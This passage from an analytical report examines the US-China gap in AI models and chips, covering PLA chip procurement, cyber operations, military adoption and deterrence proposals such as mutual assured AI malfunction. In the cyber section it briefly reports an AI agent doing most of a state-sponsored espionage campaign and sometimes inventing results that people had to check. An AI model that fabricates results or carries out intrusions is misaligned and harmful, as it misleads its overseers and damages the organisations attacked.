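*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) gives examples of what the PLA wanted these models for. One unit asked for translation, document drafting and flight path analysis. Others wanted to control groups of unmanned vehicles, run a cyber training range or produce propaganda. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA, because the PLA uses their models.

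This does link the frontier capability lag to military power, but most of these tasks do not seem to need the newest model. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Both are much smaller than the full R1, which DeepSeek had released four months earlier. The laboratory was evidently willing to use models well below China's best.

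### Which chips the records name

For that research, the laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which the US had banned from sale to China. McFaul and Bresnick also found one request for a server with H20s for a simulation project and another for supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100. They counted hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware.

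WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). More than 540 of the records list a specific AI chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, which suggest that the controls made purchases harder but did not stop them.

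Military researchers use Chinese chips too. NDTV reports that Reuters found 35 patent applications mentioning the A100 and 15 mentioning Huawei's Ascend chips, all from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with a history of defence research. A senior colonel at the defence university told Reuters a year earlier that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

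The known purchases are small. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a $55 million cluster of 474 servers for the same university. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the cluster would have about 3,800 H100-equivalents, or 0.14% of the national stock. The true number is probably much lower, because the price averages only $116,000 per server. The PLA's logistics force also signed a $2.8 million agreement to rent chips by the hour. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 160 chips running for a year.

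Nvidia dismisses the findings because the quantities are small. *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. That is a fair point about training a leading model, but a military unit can download a model that someone else has trained. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run several copies of DeepSeek-70B, and those copies could serve an entire research group.

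### What a tender cannot prove

A tender shows that a unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it or that soldiers use it. An award notice is somewhat stronger evidence, because it shows that the PLA chose a supplier. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell from their documents whether any proposal led to a system the PLA adopted. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, or whether the Nvidia chips had reached China before the controls.

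The records are also a skewed sample. Classified purchases are missing, and public notices may be aimed mainly at commercial companies that do not usually work for the PLA. According to WireScreen, military units often bought American chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the server brand does not reliably show whose chips are inside. The documents behind the CSET study of requests are no longer online and the study omits references to them, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

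The procurement records are good evidence of what the PLA wants to do with AI, but they are weak evidence of how much computing it uses. A secret cluster of 50,000 chips, for example, would not appear in any of these studies. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their data how widely the PLA uses American chips.

### Cyber operations and the value of being first

The strongest military reason to care about the frontier capability lag is the search for software flaws. Whoever discovers a new flaw may gain access to every system that has it, until the software's maker issues a fix and users install it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

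Suppose a Chinese model reaches the same ability four months later, roughly the cyber lag that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. American companies then have four months to find and repair those flaws before anyone can find them with the Chinese model. But this lead protects only systems whose owners install the repairs in that time. If an organisation takes a year, its systems stay exposed for eight months after the Chinese model catches up. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Faster repairs would then make a short American lead much more useful.

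The lead could also help American agencies attack Chinese systems. The two uses conflict somewhat, because China runs much of the same software as the United States. A patch issued to protect American users would also protect Chinese users, while keeping a flaw secret for an attack would leave both exposed.

Real attacks so far have depended less on exceptional models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An AI agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented results that people had to check. Analysts found that most of the tools were unsophisticated and open source, and that the new element was coordinating so much work at once. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited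 familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

The attackers also used Anthropic's own model. The lag of Chinese models does not limit a Chinese group that can access an American one, so account checks and access rules matter alongside chip controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

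Sustained attacks need a lot of computing, but a large state could probably supply it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, although no public model completed the whole attack. Ten thousand attempts a day would cost £650,000 a day. If all of that money went on renting H100s at $2 an hour, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the campaign would use about 18,000 chips, less than 1% of China's total.

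In cyber operations, a large stock of chips may be more valuable for defence than for attack. Defence could need far more chips, because an attacker can choose its targets while a defender has to protect every important system. Some analysts expect AI to give attackers an advantage until defenders deploy it on a similar scale.

### How armed forces adopt a general technology

An army gains little from a better model until it has trained people, connected its data and changed its procedures. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that such changes can take decades for a *general-purpose technology*, which keeps improving, has many different uses and works best when related technologies change with it. Their main example is electricity. Replacing a factory's central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy, and the big gains came only after factories reorganised around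 separate motors for each machine.

Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to affect many military activities, as electricity did through radio, searchlights, submarines and systems for controlling guns. They expect these effects to arrive slowly and to come partly through the civilian economy, because more productive factories can make more weapons. From this they derive the *industrial dependency hypothesis*, that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces backed by a strong civilian industry in that technology.

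Russia illustrates the hypothesis. Its forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for the country to take full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

If AI follows this pattern, a frontier lag of six months matters little to the military balance, because adoption takes much longer. The compute volume lag matters more, because computing power is part of the industrial base. But the industrial base also includes engineers, electricity and factories, and China is strong in some of these. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers focus on using AI widely and building it into physical products, where China's manufacturing is an advantage.

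The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay, because an army can install new software much faster than it can rewire its ships. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the next month the state-owned arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. This demonstration does not show how quickly an army can adopt such a product. Probasco and colleagues warn that the American lead in models does not guarantee that the US military will deploy AI better than the PLA.

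More recent work at RAND emphasises numbers and organisation. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example of mass, in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous fighter jets that are nine times as effective. The numbers fit Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its size. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones have 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, the square root of the difference, but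 would lose if there were fewer than 900 of them.

The law assumes that every aircraft can attack every enemy aircraft, which favours the larger force. It does not take data centres into account. A country with a tenth of its rival's AI chips could still build more drones, because the small chips they carry are much easier to make than an H100. The compute volume lag is therefore a poor guide to this kind of military strength.

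### First call on scarce chips

A government can give its armed forces priority over companies, so a country's total computing power may matter less than it seems. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a similar argument about training, for which one well-supplied laboratory could be enough. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* points out that chips sold to civilian buyers could be quietly redirected to military use once in China, where official policy blurs the line between commercial AI and the military.

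The quantities support this argument for peacetime. The largest known military cluster has at most 0.14% of the national stock, and even the wasteful version of the camera system would use only 7%. The PLA could run many of the applications in its tenders without noticeably affecting Chinese companies. A somewhat tighter national shortage would hurt the companies' customers first.

In a long war, by contrast, military systems, intelligence analysis and industrial robots would all need more chips at the same time. Phillips-Robins and Tan argue for limiting how many older chips China can collect, as well as its access to the best ones, because large quantities could power all three. China would also probably lose the chips it rents abroad, leaving it with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria counts inside the country, minus any lost to sabotage or attack.

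Ten uses as large as the camera system would need 1.92 million H100s, which is more than that entire domestic stock but only about a seventh of the 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025. The US government would have to buy or requisition that capacity from private companies, and some of it is in other countries, but the government would still have much more to draw on than China. China could reduce its need for chips by screening its data with smaller models, as in the 2,200-chip version of the camera system, but the analysis would be less thorough.

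Giving the military priority would also hurt the economy that supplies the war, and how much depends on how heavily China's chips are already used. If only a fifth are in use at any moment, as Corvino assumed, the PLA could take plenty of idle chips. If most are used as heavily as Alibaba says its own are, the PLA would take many of its chips from companies that were using them to design products, run factories or train new models.

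## Deterrence: strategic models and how each side judges the other's position

A government deters a rival by convincing it that an action would fail or would do the rival more harm than good. In AI, strategists most fear an attempt to gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other side could no longer defend itself. Each government has to judge how close its rival is to such a lead and have a response that the rival believes it would carry out. A government that misjudges the capability lag or the compute lag may threaten a rival that poses no danger or overlook a dangerous one.

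### The malfunction proposal, step by step

The best-known deterrence model for AI is *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It adapts nuclear deterrence to AI and is named after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

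The deterrence argument starts from the danger to other states. A state could dominate the rest if it alone had superintelligence, or threaten everyone's survival if it lost control of the system. This step depends mainly on the frontier capability lag. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not be decisive. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, the US would be unlikely to overpower China. But he also notes that China might be uncompetitive even with the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them on.

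Because the danger is so great, states watch each other's projects. According to AI Frontiers, an online magazine, they would watch compute, chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists. Most of these indicate compute volume, so intelligence services would infer how good a rival's best model is from how many chips the rival has.

When a state detects a rival's bid for dominance, it responds with sabotage. It might begin with covert operations to degrade a training run and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. Sabotage can reduce a lead in models far more than a lead in chips. Corrupting one training run could delay a flagship model by months. But the five largest American owners of AI chips had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while about 1.8 million are inside China. An attacker would have to disable 87% of the five owners' chips to make those totals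 equal.

Finally, no state makes the attempt, because each expects to be sabotaged. To sabotage a rival, the weaker side needs hackers or missiles, but it doesn't need as many chips as the rival has. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, but they want governments to make it safer by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and eventually using AI to help verify what a rival's data centres are used for. They also warn against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites would reveal a huge secret complex and China could see it as the bid for dominance that justifies sabotage.

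### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity.

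Mazarr also thinks the proposal reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, but the malfunction proposal requires each side to be ready to strike first.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics. They argue that intelligence agencies spy on rival technology and prepare cyberattacks against it even when little is at stake, so the agencies need no new doctrine to do the same to AI projects. They consider threats of sabotage, which the RAND critics had called "unilateral and coercive", to be self-defence, because a bid for AI dominance can itself amount to an act of war.

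The reply is persuasive about covert cyberattacks but much less so about missiles. A covert attack may also achieve too little. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the US would then back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and together they imply about a 25% chance that all three happen. Six months is roughly the current capability lag, so a delay of that length would bring China about level with the US for a while. The US would still have several times as many chips, which it could use to pull ahead again.

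Delaney expects the lack of a clear threshold to weaken deterrence, because the US could enlarge its training runs in small steps without giving China a clear moment to act. He also gives the counterargument that ambiguity can deter. Russia doesn't know which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney worry more about the lack of agreed rules, which they think could make confrontations over AI more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis.

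Some of the RAND critics prefer to make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI industries while each becomes better able to withstand an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Resilience depends on compute volume, because a country can ride out an attack only if enough chips survive in enough places. But Mazarr's methods include hiding and dispersing AI sites, which would make it harder for each side to see what the other is doing.

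### What each side can observe

The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on how well each side can observe the other's progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives threshold observability as one of the first differences between the two. The evidence on both capability lag and compute lag has large gaps, so great powers may have a less clear sense of a rival's AI progress than people often assume.

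| Evidence | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | How capable the best public model is | Stronger models that developers keep for themselves |
| Large data centres | Roughly how big a site is | Which chips are inside, who uses them and for what |
| Chips rented abroad | That a data centre exists | That its customers are Chinese |
| Smuggled chips | Occasional court cases and odd customs records | Most of the total |
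| Published research | Methods that developers chose to share | Methods they kept secret |

Comparing released models currently understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the measured lag, the writer's personal estimate, because American companies hold models back while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. eWeek reports that one Chinese AI leader also thought American companies probably had more advanced systems in internal use.

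China probably knows more about American frontier AI than the US knows about China's chips. Delaney doubts that American companies can keep Chinese intelligence from following their technical work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also describes American laboratories as easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, which partly offsets this by letting American officials test the models directly. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing them, the US would lose some of its best evidence about the capability lag.

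CSIS expects China to hide the most important sites. A cluster could occupy an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near a large dam, where its power use would not stand out. With cooling and networking, 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts, while a large smelter uses several hundred. China could therefore plausibly hide a cluster big enough for a serious training run this way, but one the size of Colossus 2 would be much harder to disguise. CSIS thinks the US might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happened, a delay longer than the capability lag.

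The November 2026 remote-access rule could make rented chips easier to count, because data centre operators will have to tell the Commerce Department about large Chinese customers when they apply for a licence. The rule could also push some customers to use front companies, in which case the official count would appear more accurate without being so.

### How each lag can mislead

A rival that matches leading models on benchmarks can cause alarm even if it cannot deploy its own model widely. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by September. In the same article, Samm Sacks, an American scholar of China, calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". But Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, was already turning away new subscribers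 in July. An official who looked only at that month's ranking would have known that China could build such a model, but not how many copies it could run.

The release of R1 in January 2025 caused similar alarm, partly because people misread DeepSeek's costs, but there was also a real intelligence failure. AI Frontiers cites a report in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, in which senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. They could not have foreseen it by counting chips, because much of R1's efficiency came from better algorithms.

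AI Frontiers also describes how chip counts could lead to an unnecessary attack. The US might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China is racing towards superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. If Washington sabotages the data centres, Beijing may retaliate against what it sees as an unprovoked attack. Each side could also decide to strike first because it expects the other to strike once it suspects a breakthrough. This danger grows if progress is fast, because waiting for better information is then riskier.

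A low chip count can also give false reassurance. China's total stock of chips is only about as large as OpenAI's, but if the Chinese government took over all of it, it could run a project on the scale of the best-supplied American laboratory. If the project aimed to build a single system that finds unknown software flaws, a ten-to-one American advantage in chips would give little protection.

Uncertainty could lead each side to overrate the other on the measure it knows least about. Analysts know the capability lag to within a few months, but the high estimate of China's chip stock is more than two and a half times the low one, and a cautious American planner might assume the high figure. A cautious Chinese planner has better information about China's chips, but might assume that American companies have unreleased models far ahead of anything public.

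### Does a large gap in chips deter or provoke?

A large US lead in chips could deter China by persuading it that an AI-driven attack would fail. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that with nine times China's compute, the US could set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. But attackers can choose their targets, so the lead protects the US better in a long contest of AI production than against a single surprise attack.

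The same gap could also provoke China, especially if China expected it to keep widening, because a state that thinks its position will only get worse has a reason to act early. If Nvidia's output keeps growing much faster than Huawei's, Chinese leaders could come to see the next few years as their last chance to prevent American dominance. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticizes advocates of an overwhelming American lead for saying too little about how China would react to one.

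Sabotage would be a natural response for a country in that position, but it would delay a particular model more than it would close the gap in chips. Pressure on Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would affect the chip supply directly. As a rough calculation, suppose that in the crisis China lost its rented chips, kept its 1.8 million and added Huawei's estimated 880,000 over one year, while the rest of the world kept about 18 million and added none. The ratio of the rest of the world's chips to China's would fall from ten to one to about seven to one. If Nvidia instead delivered its estimated 23 million H100-equivalents that year, the ratio would rise to about 15 to one.

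Stopping TSMC would therefore keep the gap from widening, but it would leave the US far ahead, and China would risk a war by doing it. The calculation also overstates China's position, because Huawei depends partly on foreign memory. AI chips are therefore another reason for a confrontation over Taiwan, but not a sufficient one. Delaney also sees a link in the other direction, because attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting had already started over Taiwan.

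China can respond to tighter AI controls by restricting rare earths, which go into missiles and drones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington has to consider such restrictions before it tightens the controls. American data centres also use many Chinese components. Restricting supplies is much less dangerous than missile strikes on data centres, and the threat is more believable because China can carry it out in stages and has already used it in trade negotiations.

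Beijing has so far shown little sign of desperation over the volume gap. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound disadvantage and regard using AI as no less important than having the best model. Beijing's refusal to let companies import H200s supports this view. A government that expected to lose everything within two years for lack of chips would probably accept them, unless it feared dependence on the US even more.

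A concentrated national project seems a more likely response than an attack. CSIS says China has been connecting data centres into a national computing network since 2022, and expects it to build very large clusters for at least one leading laboratory. Such a project would shorten the capability lag but leave fewer chips for everyone else in China who needs them. It might also frighten the US, just as Hendrycks and colleagues say an American project would frighten China.

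Specialists disagree about whether speed is itself the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, covers several ways the race could cause instability, but in one of the papers the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could be stabilising.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

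The size of the American lead became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needs time to keep up. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

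Amodei also says that if democracies alone slow down by more than the American lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible and calls for tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. President Trump opposes any slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

Qian objects that Amodei does not quantify his limit. On a trip to Washington, she asked people who wanted a larger lead how large it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the lead will never feel sufficient, because people who see China behind on models can always point to another Chinese advantage. They mention that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that China lacks chips, not power. They also mention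 Chinese researchers returning from abroad, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Her conversations are anecdotal, and some people have named a sufficient lead. Moolenaar asked for at least ten times China's compute, and Phillips-Robins and Tan suggested eight or nine times. Both targets are for compute volume, but the fear that a slowdown would let China pull ahead is about who has the best model. Nobody in this dispute has said how many months ahead the best US model would need to be.

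### Which lag measures the time available?

Amodei's limit is correct if China keeps progressing at its present speed. Suppose the US is seven months ahead and halves its rate of progress. China then gains half a month every month and catches up after 14 months. By then, American development is seven months behind its original schedule, a delay equal to its initial lead. A sharper or milder slowdown would change when China catches up, but the delay at that point would still be seven months.

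The result changes if Chinese progress slows as well:

| Chinese speed, compared with today | Months until China draws level | Delay in American development by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 7 months |
| 75% | 28 | 14 months |
| 60% | 70 | 35 months |
| 50% | Never | No limit |

To get one extra year from a seven-month lead, the US would need Chinese progress to slow to 79% of its present speed. To get two extra years, it would need progress to slow to 65%.

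If the United States slowed down, China would probably slow down to some extent too, because its developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without those models, China's lag would be twice as long. As Chinese developers approached the slower American frontier, they would have fewer new results to copy and would have to find more of their own, at a pace that depends on compute.

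Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. A Chinese laboratory working alone would then progress at about 53% of the full American speed. If the US halved its speed, China would need about two decades to close a seven-month gap, so in practice it might not catch up. ChinaTalk cites a compute gap of 16 to one between the two countries' leading laboratories. Parrack's speed advantage is roughly the square root of the compute ratio, so a 16 to one gap would make American research four times as fast.

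The main weakness in this argument is that China could pool its compute for research. Parrack says that if China put half its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match that with a small fraction of its own. OpenAI, the best supplied, would need 30% to 45% of its chips, if half of China's domestic stock is about 900,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI has 2 to 3 million. OpenAI could spare that many, but it is not a small fraction, and laboratories with fewer chips would struggle to match China. Parrack also says the US would have about 17 times as much compute as China left over for other uses. That is correct if all American research combined uses only as much compute as China's. If five American laboratories each matched China separately, the US would have 13 times as much left over.

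Parrack warns that a country could erase most of the American capability lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters, and that American laboratories are not yet on course to stop a determined government from doing so. After such a theft, the lead in months would prove a very poor measure of the time available, but the compute ratio would still indicate how much faster the US could improve the stolen model and how many more copies it could run.

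The US can therefore use the capability lead to estimate how much time it has if China goes on copying successfully, and the compute ratio to estimate how much more it might have if copying becomes harder. The estimate from compute is less certain because it depends on how well chips convert into research, and a government that relied on it would risk losing its lead if it misjudged that conversion.

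ChinaTalk considers another way to gain time, in which American companies develop new models as fast as before but test them for six more months before release. Chinese companies would get new American models to learn from about six months later, so the true gap might not change much. But public benchmarks would at first show China almost level, because Chinese companies would keep releasing models that drew on earlier American ones. Unless the two governments knew about the unreleased American models, both could conclude that the US had lost its lead, even though the policy had preserved it.
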